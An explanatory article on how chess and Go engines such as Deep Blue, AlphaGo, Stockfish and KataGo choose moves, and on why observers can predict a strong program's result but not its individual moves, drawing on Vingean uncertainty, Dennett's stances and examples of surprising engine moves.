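# Limits of human prediction of machine behaviour in games such as chess

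## How does a game program choose a move, and what can be predicted about it?

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no hidden information and no element of chance. Programs, which players call engines, now play both games better than any person. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in March 2016, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. People who watch such programs can often tell who will win, but much less often what the program will play next or why it chose a move. Games are good material for studying this gap because every move is recorded and every game has a result.

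### The two games

A chess player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no legal move saves it. Each side starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares. Each square's name combines a letter for its column and a number for its row, from a1 in White's left-hand corner to h8 diagonally opposite. Many chess games end in a draw, for instance by stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but their king is not under attack. In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. Stones stay in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, and there are no draws under the usual scoring.

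*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves for a typical chess position and about 80 moves for a game. For Go it gives about 250 and 150. These figures imply roughly 35 to the power 80 possible sequences of moves in chess, a number with 124 digits, and 250 to the power 150 in Go, a number with 360 digits. Every position has a definite result under perfect play, which a machine could in principle find by searching all continuations, but in practice no machine can, so a program has to limit its search. It can stop a line early and judge the position it has reached, or it can look at only some of the moves. Both families of program described below do both, but they differ in where the judgement and the selection come from.

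### Deep search with a handcrafted evaluation

A program like Deep Blue starts by listing its legal moves. It tries each one on an internal board, lists the opponent's possible replies, then its own replies to those, and so on, building a tree of continuations. Programmers call this process search and measure its depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side.

At the end of each line of moves, the program gives the position a score, called the evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the engine Stockfish computed it in 2016, and adds that Deep Blue had a very similar design. Experts choose features of a position, such as the pieces left on the board, the pawn structure or the safety of the king. Each feature has a weight, and the evaluation is the weighted sum. If White is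 a pawn ahead (+1.0) but has an exposed king (−0.4), the position is worth +0.6 pawns to White. The sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side has just taken a queen and the other is about to take back. The program therefore plays out the pending captures and checks in a short extra search, and applies the formula only once the position is quiet.

The program then passes the numbers back up the tree by the minimax rule, which assumes that the program will choose its best move on each of its turns and that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose there are two candidate moves with two replies each. The replies to move A lead to +0.6 and −3.0, and the replies to move B lead to +0.2 and +0.1. Although A could lead to the highest score, the program plays B, which guarantees at least +0.1, because the opponent would answer A with the reply that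 leads to −3.0. If the program had examined B first, it could have rejected A as soon as it found the −3.0, without examining any further replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result, but other shortcuts can. Null-move pruning, for example, assumes that passing would be worse than any real move, which is false in some endgames.

According to an estimate in the Stockfish documentation, an engine without these shortcuts would reach a depth of only 8 plies, maybe 10, even at millions of positions a second. Seeing a checkmate five moves ahead takes 9 plies. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) compares Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, with Kasparov, who examined about two. A patient person could check any single line of such a search by hand, but not the whole tree, on which the choice of move depends.

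### Networks, tree search and self-play

Researchers had long thought that Go was too complex for this approach because a good way to evaluate positions seemed out of reach. AlphaGo's designers used neural networks, which learn by adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters to fit examples. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being played. The team trained one on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human expert's move. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the team adjusted it to win instead of to imitate experts. Through this self-play, the copy came to beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

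A value network takes a position and estimates who will win. The first attempt at one was trained on complete human games and memorised their outcomes. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network could identify the game and reproduce its result without evaluating the position. The team then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game. After training on these, the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

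AlphaGo chooses a move by using the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play. One simulation goes as follows.

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program walks down the tree, at every turn taking the move with the highest sum *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through this move. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* the number of times the search has tried it.
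2. On reaching the edge of the tree, the program can add the new position and store the policy network's probabilities for the moves available there.
3. The value network estimates the winner. A faster and cruder policy also plays the game out to the end, and the program averages the two verdicts.
4. The average goes back up the path and updates *Q* and *N* for every move on it.

When the search is over, AlphaGo plays the move that it has tried most often.

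The bonus can lead the program to play a move that its own policy network rated improbable. Suppose two moves have the same average so far. The policy network gave the first a probability of 40% and the second 2%, and the search has tried the first 39 times and the second never. Their bonuses are in the proportion 0.40/40 = 0.01 to 0.02/1 = 0.02, so the next simulation tries the second move. If the lines that follow it turn out well, its average rises, the search tries it more often, and the program may end up playing it.

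The network trained to imitate people guided AlphaGo's search better than the stronger network trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a range of promising moves, while self-play had taught the stronger network to settle on one. AlphaGo therefore contained a fair predictor of human experts' moves. The paper gives an example from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion. AlphaGo predicted his reply in the line its search had visited most. Fan Hui played a different move, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted.

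AlphaZero, the later program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe, does without human games. A single network takes a position *s* and returns both the move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, the expected result. It begins with random parameters and plays itself. After each game, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing. Here *z* is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), and **π** is the distribution over moves that the tree search arrived at. The left-hand part pulls the value towards the results that in fact occurred. The other part pulls the move probabilities towards the search's preferences, so that the policy network learns to forecast what the program's own search will favour. The next search starts from that forecast and improves on it.

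In a 100-game match at one minute a move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 games and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's method can be used to learn other games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Stockfish and KataGo today

The two families have since become more alike. Stockfish has won the main engine championship 19 times, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It still runs an alpha-beta search, at over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, but a small neural network, presented in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, now evaluates the positions. The developers deleted the handcrafted formula in August 2023, by which time it was about 250 rating points weaker, according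 to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page. For version 18, the Stockfish team could train networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, an engine of AlphaZero's type. Version 19, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, gained up to 44 further points in the Stockfish team's own tests. The search has also become very selective. At great depth, version 15.1 followed an average of about 1.5 moves per ply out of the 20 to 40 available, and the Stockfish documentation says that it therefore misses some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would find.

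KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine, is closer to AlphaZero. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports training the original version in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains that the network's policy output is trained to match the result of the tree search, and its value output to predict the winner of the self-play game. During training, the network also predicts the opponent's next move and the final owner of each point on the board. These extra predictions speed up learning, but the engine does not use them when it plays. Volunteers have contributed over 106 million training games to the public run that began in 2020. In August 2026, the KataGo project began moving its self-play to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

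### Four things one may try to predict

An observer's success at predicting an engine's next move is usually measured by move agreement, the share of positions in which two players, or a player and a predictor, name the same move. AlphaGo's imitation network agreed with human experts in 57.0% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier programs. A random guess among 250 legal moves would be right 0.4% of the time. In these tests machines predicted people, which is easier than people predicting machines if the machine is the better player.

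Predicting the reason for a move is harder to score than predicting the move itself, because the engine records evaluations or visit counts, while the observer usually wants a plan or a threat. One workable check is to change the position slightly and ask the observer what the engine would play. An observer who knew the reason for the original move should usually be right, unlike one who guessed the move by luck or habit.

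People commonly predict the result of a game with Elo ratings or win probabilities. An Elo rating measures a player's strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result, regardless of the position on the board. On the scale in the AlphaGo paper, a lead of 230 points corresponds to a 79% chance of winning. A win probability is an engine's estimate of one side's chance of winning from a given position.

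Draws complicate both numbers. Stockfish's developers scale its evaluation so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent at one particular speed of play. Lecture slides from the University at Buffalo give the expected score as the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. If the better side drew every game it didn't win, the same position would have an expected score of 75%. Between top engines, the favourite may be clear while the result of a single game remains uncertain. The Stockfish documentation calls 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing victory, though it amounts to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. Stockfish's lead over people is too large to measure properly, because a person would have to play long enough to collect at least a handful of wins and draws.

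Predicting when machines will reach a given strength means forecasting progress in a field of research, and no position or rating list can determine the date. Silver, Huang and colleagues report that before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the common opinion was that such a win was at least a decade away.

### One position, four questions

In a position with only a white king on e1, a white queen on d1 and a black king on e5, and with White to move, White can force checkmate in at most ten moves. The result can be looked up in an endgame tablebase, a database of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Anyone who knows this can predict with near certainty that a competent engine playing White will win.

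The next move is harder to predict than the result. White has 21 legal moves. Three of them, queen to d4, d5 or d6, put the queen next to the black king with nothing guarding it, so Black takes it and draws. The other 18 all keep the win. An observer who is sure of the result has little basis for choosing among those 18, unless the engine is known to play the shortest mate and the observer can work out which move starts it.

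Suppose the observer predicts that the king will move to e2, reasoning from the textbook principle that the queen cannot give mate without the king's help, and the engine plays that move. The prediction counts fully towards move agreement. But the engine may have chosen the move because its search found a mate one move sooner there, or because several moves had equal scores and this one came first in the list. Moving the black king to another square and repeating the test would help distinguish these cases.

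Later in the same ending, the black king might stand on h8 and the white queen on e7, with the white king still far away. Black's only legal move is then king to g8. A beginner who has just learned the rules can predict that move with complete confidence, but may not know whether White can force a win. Neither the beginner nor a grandmaster could learn from this position in which year a program would first beat a world champion.

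## Why can an observer expect a program to win without knowing its next move?

Anyone who follows chess would bet on Stockfish against a human opponent, though few could name its tenth move. They can't look up the result in a tablebase, as they could for the ending with king and queen against king, because no database covers the starting position. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI encyclopedia Arbital, describes an observer who is less confident of the program's exact actions and more confident of their final outcome. The term refers to Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell told him that no one could write it. An author who could work out everything such a character would think of would already be as clever as the character.

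### The argument, premise by premise

The entry applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue. Written out in steps, it goes as follows.

1. If an observer could always name the program's move in time, the observer could play that move.
2. An observer who always played the program's moves would play as well as the program.
3. The observer does not play as well as the program.
4. Therefore the observer cannot always name the program's move in time.

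The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting one of them. Premise 1 holds if the observer predicts from the position on the board, with the clock running and no other program to help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, which generalises the conclusion to less and more intelligent agents, includes the same condition, "without machine aid". Premise 2 holds because a chess player's strength depends entirely on the moves they make. An observer who played the program's moves against it would score about half the points over many games, as a second copy of the program would.

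Whether premise 3 is true depends on the observer and the program. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) records that Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5. The 1996 result suggests that he was the better player then, so at that time the argument gave no reason to think he couldn't predict the machine. It did apply to Deep Blue's programmers, who could not play at its level.

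A player must be as strong as an opponent to predict its moves perfectly, but strength isn't enough. *Expected Creative Surprises*, an essay by the artificial intelligence writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that the player would also have to reproduce the opponent's limitations and errors, which is a problem of psychology rather than chess. Even a perfect player would not know which of two equally good moves Deep Blue would choose.

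The conclusion rules out only a perfect record, so the observer may still be right about most moves. Over a game of 40 moves, an observer who could name 95% of the program's moves would still miss two on average, and two mistakes can easily lose a game. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the same reasoning as a proof about any system smarter than people. He claims only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict such a system's actions, even knowing its goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof and adds that predictions may still do better than chance. Premise 3 needs no evidence for a system that is smarter than people by definition, but in chess somebody has to establish it by playing.

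The argument shows only that an observer cannot predict every move of a program that plays better than the observer does. It doesn't establish the stronger claims made in some sources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that uncertainty about a system's actions increases as the system becomes more capable, and Arbital says that observers become less sure of a chess program's next move as they become more confident of its power. Once a program is better than the observer, additional strength can make a particular move easier to predict. If one capture wins a rook and every other move loses, an observer who sees this can predict a strong program's move with more confidence than a weak program's, because the weak program might overlook the capture.

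### What the belief "it plays well" predicts

If the observer can't name the moves, what does it mean to believe that a program plays well? *Belief in Intelligence*, another essay by Yudkowsky, considers this question using a game between two humans, Kasparov and "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in contention for the world title. Yudkowsky is a weak player, and can guess either man's next move only by picking the best move he can find himself. He would therefore make the same guess for both men in any given position, so his belief that Kasparov is the better player has no effect on his predictions of single moves.

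Believing that Kasparov is a better chess player than Mr. G affects an observer's prediction of the result. The possible final positions fall into three classes: wins for Kasparov, draws, and wins for Mr. G. The better the observer thinks Kasparov is relative to Mr. G, the more probability he gives to the first class. Each class contains an immense number of positions, but the belief can still be tested, because Kasparov could fail to win. Elo ratings make the prediction precise, since a given lead in points implies a given expected result, whatever moves are played.

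The essay compares this with a friend driving a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict which way the car will turn at each crossing, but confidently expects to reach the airport, and would be just as confident if the drive had begun in another part of town. The passenger only has to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, knows the streets and plans well enough to get there.

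An observer of a chess program relies on similar knowledge, including knowledge of the program's goal. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Stockfish as steering the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, but adds that skill at steering does not determine the destination. Two equally able generals can fight for opposite sides. If a programmer reversed the sign of an engine's evaluation, the same search would look for ways to lose. Observers of ordinary chess hardly notice that they rely on knowing the goal, because it is so obvious.

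The observer also needs evidence of the program's skill, which comes from past games. The four-step argument is a reason to doubt one's predictions of moves, but not a reason to expect a win. Finally, the program must be skilled enough to beat this opponent from this position. An engine that begins in a lost position will lose to perfect play, and strong Go programs have lost to opponents that researchers built to exploit their weaknesses.

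Several readers who commented on the essay found nothing remarkable in predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. They gave the examples of a pinball, which takes an unpredictable path but still drops into the hole at the bottom, and a thermostat set to 20°C, which keeps the room at that temperature although nobody can say when it will switch the heating on. Another reader replied that the pinball differs from a chess player. Someone who knows the probability of each bounce can work out where the ball will end up without assuming it has a goal, but knowing the probabilities of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict that he will win.

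The thermostat is a better comparison because, like a chess program, it corrects for whatever happens. It shows that an outcome can be more predictable than the steps leading to it, even without great intelligence. But the thermostat's switching is hard to predict because it depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. In chess, the observer can see everything that determines the best move but lacks the calculation needed to find it.

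### An example with invented numbers

A single scale can measure both kinds of uncertainty. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p* and the event happens, the surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits. An event with a probability of 50% carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with 25% carries 2 bits. The average surprise that the forecaster should expect is the entropy of the forecast:

*H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

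Suppose that an observer looks at a middlegame position and considers five moves possible.

| Move | Probability | Surprise if played (bits) | Probability × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| B | 25% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 15% | 2.74 | 0.41 |
| D | 10% | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| E | 10% | 3.32 | 0.33 |

The last column adds up to 2.1 bits, slightly more than the uncertainty among four equally likely moves. The same observer gives the program a 99% chance of winning. The entropy of that forecast is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits.

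Part of the difference arises because there are five moves and only two outcomes, a win or no win. An observer with no information would have 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the move and 1 bit about the outcome. The observer in the example has 91% of the maximum uncertainty about the move and 8% of the maximum about the outcome.

The gap between uncertainty about the moves and uncertainty about the result becomes much larger over a whole game, because the bits for each move add up. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives this as a reason for scoring forecasts by logarithms, because the total is the same whether several things are treated as one big question or as separate ones. If the program makes 40 moves and the observer has 2.1 bits of uncertainty before each, the total is 84 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 2 × 10²⁵ equally likely sequences. The uncertainty about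 the result is still 0.08 bits, which is possible because an enormous number of sequences end in a win for the program.

These numbers measure how unsure the observer is, not how accurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if moves given a 10% probability occur about one time in ten. *Expected Creative Surprises* shows that anyone can achieve this without knowing any chess. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, an observer can give each a probability of 1/37, and this is calibrated because exactly one of the 37 will be played. But such a forecast has an entropy of 5.2 bits and doesn't favour any move over another. The observer in the example has reduced the uncertainty to 2.1 bits, which is useful only if moves given the same probability as A are played 40% of the time.

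Statistical models can produce forecasts of this form for real positions. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) describes a model that sets odds on every legal move, as a bookmaker does for horses, using information about the skill of the player to move. The favourite may be "odds-on", with a probability well above one half, or only slightly more likely than the second most likely move. In the table, move A is the favourite but not odds-on, so an observer who predicts it expects to be wrong more often than right.

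### The same forecast of moves with the opposite result

An observer's probabilities for a program's individual moves do not determine what result the observer expects. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On every turn, the observer writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its move at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. Yudkowsky imagines the same device for Kasparov in *Expected Creative Surprises* and says that he could easily beat it.

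Suppose that on each turn the observer assigns a 2% probability to a move that seems to throw away the queen. The chance that RandomBlue plays such a move at least once in 40 turns is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%, and it will usually lose the queen for nothing. For Deep Blue, the 2% is the observer's estimate of the chance that the sacrifice works for a reason the observer has missed. So if Deep Blue gives up its queen, it probably gets something better in return.

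The same point explains how an observer playing against Deep Blue should react to a surprise. Deep Blue plays the move to which it assigns the highest expected value, so if it plays a move *z* that the observer thought unlikely, it rated *z* above every alternative, including the observer's favourite. The alternatives may have been worse than they looked, but in most cases *z* was better than it looked, and the observer should expect the rest of the game to go worse than they had thought. A queen sacrifice is weaker evidence of a strong move when the program is already losing, because it had no good alternatives. After a surprising move by RandomBlue, by contrast, the observer can expect to win sooner.

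The observer can hold these different expectations because nobody can work through all the games that might follow from a position. With unlimited calculation, the observer would know whether the sacrifice worked without relying on the player's reputation. Arbital calls this ability logical omniscience, meaning knowledge of everything that follows from what one already knows.

### Dennett's three stances

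The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three ways an observer can predict what a machine will do, using a chess computer as his example.

To predict a machine's behaviour from the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to its physical state and follows the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but pointless in practice. People use the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, such as when they predict that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

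Someone taking the design stance ignores the machine's physics and assumes that every part works as designed. If they know the program, they can work out its move by following its instructions, and they will be right unless the machine malfunctions. Dennett wrote that the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Knowing the design can still help someone make general predictions. For example, someone who knows how heavily Stockfish prunes its search can predict that it will miss some short checkmates, without knowing what it will play instead.

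A predictor who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational agent. The predictor ascribes to it goals, such as checkmate and capturing pieces, and information about the position, then looks for the most rational move. Dennett does not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. The predictor's calculation is the same whether one calls the ascribed states "beliefs" or an "information store".

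This method replaces the question "What will the computer play?" with "What is the best move here?", which predictors have to answer using their own chess ability. If there is a checkmate in one move, almost any player will see it and predict it correctly. If 18 moves all keep the win, as in the queen ending, a predictor can't tell which one the computer will play by assuming it is rational. If the best move depends on something ten moves ahead that the predictor hasn't seen, the predictor will name an inferior move and be wrong. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the method may fail in both of the last two cases, and he described the predictor in the second as "not so good as the computer" at finding the best move. A strong player could regard that as a minor reservation then, 26 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but it now applies to everyone.

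The intentional stance therefore leads to the same limit as the four-step argument. It also explains why Yudkowsky's guesses for Kasparov and for Mr. G are identical, since he uses his own chess skill to make both. An observer can predict the result without finding any moves, just by assuming that the program aims at checkmate and is better than its opponent at finding ways to achieve it.

Dennett says that when other people do something unexpected, we usually start by revising our view of what they know, and question their rationality only later. An observer who assumes that Deep Blue saw something when it gave up its queen reasons the same way.

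### Objections

Many of a strong program's moves are easy to predict, most obviously when only one move is legal. Yudkowsky lists some predictions that even he can make about Kasparov: he is more likely to open by advancing the king's pawn two squares than the pawn on the g-file, he will not allow a checkmate on the next move, and, less certainly, he will not leave his queen to be taken. This is consistent with the conclusion that the observer cannot name *every* move. The unpredictable moves occur where the program's calculation goes beyond the observer's, or where several moves are about equally good. Some games are so small that no machine can out-calculate a person. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Premise 3 is then false, because the person plays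 perfectly too.

An observer who could reliably recognise the best chess move on sight could also find it, because a position has only about 35 legal moves and the observer could try each one. For single moves, reliable recognition would therefore amount to strong play, which premise 3 rules out. This answers another objection, that recognising a good move is easier than finding one, so spectators who often understand a brilliant move once it is played could perhaps have predicted it.

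The objection is more plausible for long sequences. A checkmate five moves deep is hard to find among all the possible continuations, but a competent player can check it in a minute once shown the line. Recognising it this way can't help a spectator predict the move, because it relies on information the spectator gets only after the move. Sometimes even seeing the solution beforehand would not help. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century. That person could understand cooling a house with river water, but wouldn't recognise the sketch as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know the facts that explain why it works.

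A more basic objection, from a reader's comment on Arbital's entry, is that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict its exact moves. This is true in principle, but at one minute per position, a person would take about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of Deep Blue's search at 200 million positions a second. The words "in time" in premise 1 exclude this case. Even without them, the objection wouldn't refute the argument, because a person with unlimited time and paper could also play Deep Blue's moves and would then be as strong as Deep Blue, as premise 2 implies. The limit on prediction is therefore a matter of resources, because a person could follow every step of the program given enough time. If a program is deterministic, a second computer running it under the same conditions could predict it perfectly.

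A program can be unpredictable without being large or good at anything. Some people argued that human beings cannot be machines because no set of rules governs what they do. Alan Turing (1950) replied that we could not be sure of finding such rules even if they existed. As evidence, he described a program he had set up on the computer at Manchester using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried.

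Listing all the replies is not a practical way to meet Turing's challenge. There are about 10¹⁶ possible inputs, and at two seconds each the machine would need roughly 600 million years to answer them. The challenger sees only inputs and outputs, and could compute any reply if given the program. Someone watching a chess engine is in a different position. Stockfish's source code is public, but its users still cannot work out its moves in their heads. The Manchester program also had no opponent to beat, so the challenger could not predict a result instead of a reply.

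Turing's example raises the objection that surprise doesn't prove strength, since bad players are unpredictable too. A player who picks at random among 35 legal moves leaves the observer with 5.1 bits of uncertainty, far more than the engine in the table. Yudkowsky also accepts that a program weaker than a person may be hard to predict, because it searches among options that people don't usually consider. The four-step argument is compatible with this because it infers unpredictability from strength, and the reverse inference would be a fallacy. Strong players are also not the only ones whose results can be predicted without knowing their moves. As a reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* observed, someone who plays against a random mover cannot foresee its moves but can be just as confident of the result, in this case their own win.

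An observer should therefore interpret a surprising move in light of what they already know about the player. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong engine surprises the observer on 20% of its moves and a beginner on 50%. If an unknown opponent is equally likely to be either, one surprising move lowers the probability that it is the engine from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. If the opponent's past results had already made the observer 99.9% sure that it was the engine, the same surprise lowers this only to about 99.75%. Yudkowsky writes that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes of losing. That inference is justified because he takes the player's superiority as given. An observer who doesn't know the opponent should first find out how its earlier games ended.

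## Why do strong programs' moves surprise experts?

An observer can learn little from a surprising move without knowing what produced it. Strong programs produce such moves in at least five ways:

1. They search further than a person can.
2. They examine moves that trained players discard at sight.
3. They may pursue a different objective from the one people assume.
4. Some of them learned to evaluate positions without human teaching.
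5. They have bugs, make random choices and depend on the clock.

A strong move found by deep search can look as bad as a mistake caused by a bug. In the matches of 1997 and 2016, experts took some strong moves for mistakes and some mistakes caused by bugs for strong moves.

### Search beyond human reach

A program judges a move by the position at the end of the line it calculates. An expert who follows the same line less far judges an earlier position. Suppose a program gives up a pawn with the first move of a line and wins a rook with its seventh. An expert who calculates only as far as the program's fifth move sees only that the program is a pawn down, and calls the first move a mistake.

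*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), an account by the machine's designers, lists a strong emphasis on search extensions among the reasons for the machine's success. An extension follows selected lines further than the rest. The 1997 version had 512 chess chips working in parallel, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997).

A program's search deepens more slowly the longer it runs, because the number of continuations multiplies with every ply. Murray Campbell explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that a program like Deep Blue gets much of the benefit of its search in the first few seconds. Searching one more ply may then take its last two minutes, but can still change which move it chooses.

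Experts may also be surprised by what a program overlooks, since people see further than programs in some positions. When the two sides' pawns block each other, the pieces have few ways to interact, and a player can plan an attack 10 or 20 moves ahead with little calculation. Campbell, a former Alberta champion, used this method against chess programs, though he says that modern ones eventually beat him. Deep Blue also missed things just beyond its search. Schaeffer and Plaat report that it could have drawn the first game of the 1997 match after the exchange of queens if it had searched a few plies deeper.

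### Moves that people discard at sight

Campbell compares a chess player's judgement to a set of censors, which rule out most moves as senseless so that the player thinks only about the few that remain. They do the same for the opponent's replies. This saves an enormous amount of work, and the censors are almost always right. But even the best players' censors have small gaps, where they rule out a good move. A program that starts by listing every legal move doesn't share these gaps, so it can find a sequence that people later call beautiful, although they would never have considered its first move.

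Many times, Deep Blue played a move that upset its developers, who assumed it was a bug. After a long investigation, they found that every other move would have lost or made the position significantly worse. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, whom IBM hired to test the machine, sent the team daily notes about moves that looked suspicious to him, including some that Deep Blue considered but did not play. Sometimes the team found a fault in the search or the evaluation, but in other cases Benjamin was wrong. Campbell says that as the programs improved, a strange move was almost always a good one, provided the team had debugged the program.

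Today's engines don't examine all moves equally, so they can miss strong moves too. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, demonstrated this with a composed problem called Plaskett's Puzzle. Several of the world's strongest grandmasters failed to solve it at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only Mikhail Tal succeeded. White forces checkmate by giving up a knight on the third move and then a newly promoted queen, while Black twice turns a pawn into a knight instead of a queen. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the mate is 29 plies deep, but Stockfish 14 did not find the first move until it reported a depth of about 40. Stockfish examines the moves that look best first and searches the later ones less deeply. Maharaj, Polson and Turk think it placed the sacrifice near the end of its list because other moves leave White with more pieces.

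Leela Chess Zero never found the mate. Its policy network gave the correct first move a probability of 7.40% and another move 15.75%. Of the 60 million positions it examined, only 0.36% came after the correct move. A policy network trained by self-play works much like Campbell's censors, but it need not overlook the same moves as a person.

### A different objective

An expert who calculates perfectly can still predict the wrong move if the program has a different goal from the one the expert assumes. In Go, a player needs to finish only half a point ahead to win, but people often judge a position by the size of the lead. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so when it was ahead it could choose a move that gave up points if that made the win more likely.

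| Move | Chance of winning | Margin if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1.5 points |
| B | 90% | 20.5 points |
| C | 99% | 8.5 points |

AlphaGo would reject B and have no preference between A and C. If it plays A, a commentator who counts points will say it has thrown away seven. Human players have good reason to prefer a larger lead, since it protects them against their own later mistakes. Blay's *Some questions after move 37*, a blog post from the week of the 2016 match, makes this point and adds that AlphaGo's apparent mistakes late in a game made its strength hard to judge.

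KataGo gives some weight to the margin as well as to the chance of winning, so it would choose C over A. Before a match against KataGo in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, widely considered the best Go player in the world, told the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun that AlphaGo would settle for winning by half a point, whereas KataGo keeps widening the gap. A player used to AlphaGo's slack moves in won positions would mispredict KataGo's moves there.

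All losses count the same in chess, so a program that is losing needs some other way to choose among its moves, and designers usually make it prolong the game. Leela has a separate network output that estimates how many moves remain. In Plaskett's Puzzle, it rated all of White's moves as losing and spent 92.4% of its search on the one it estimated would make the game last longest. Someone who assumed that it was looking for the best practical chance of saving the game would have expected it to concentrate on other moves.

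### An evaluation learned without human teaching

People chose everything in Deep Blue's evaluation, including how much each of the roughly 8,000 patterns its chips could recognise by 1997 was worth, and in what circumstances. If the machine played a strange move, Campbell could in principle trace it to a particular value, but this was slow, painful work that took most of his time. The evaluation also lacked some knowledge that every grandmaster has. A rook and two pawns against a rook and one pawn on the same side of the board is normally a draw, but Deep Blue would have counted the extra pawn as an advantage and played on for hours, so the team had people decide on draw offers.

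No one chooses the features in a program that learns from self-play, and training does not reward it for following human principles. If breaking a principle tends to win in a certain kind of position, the network will learn to rate such positions highly. An expert who disagrees with the evaluation has no list of patterns and values to consult. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that the maker of a handcrafted program knows all its nuances, whereas AlphaGo had picked things up for itself.

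The AlphaGo of 2016 had learned partly from people, since its policy network began by imitating human experts. Fan Hui, the European champion it had beaten in October 2015, later described its decisions as free of the tradition, theory and teaching of human play, a description that is true of AlphaZero but not of AlphaGo. Toby Manning, who refereed Fan Hui's match, could not tell which player was the machine except by its calm style and use of time. Five months and much more training later, AlphaGo played moves in Seoul that professionals called inhuman. This change is consistent with self-play gradually moving a program away from human habits, but AlphaGo had also become much stronger.

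### Bugs, random choices and the clock

In February 1997, three months before the rematch with Kasparov, Deep Blue began registering a queen that was not on the board. A newly designed chip caused the error, and the team needed two weeks to adjust the software. Most bugs are harder to notice. Campbell says that a chess program may contain horrendous errors and still play reasonable moves, because its search looks for lines that win material and avoid losing it. One wrong value in the evaluation worsens the program's moves without making them nonsensical, so outsiders rarely see a clear sign of a bug.

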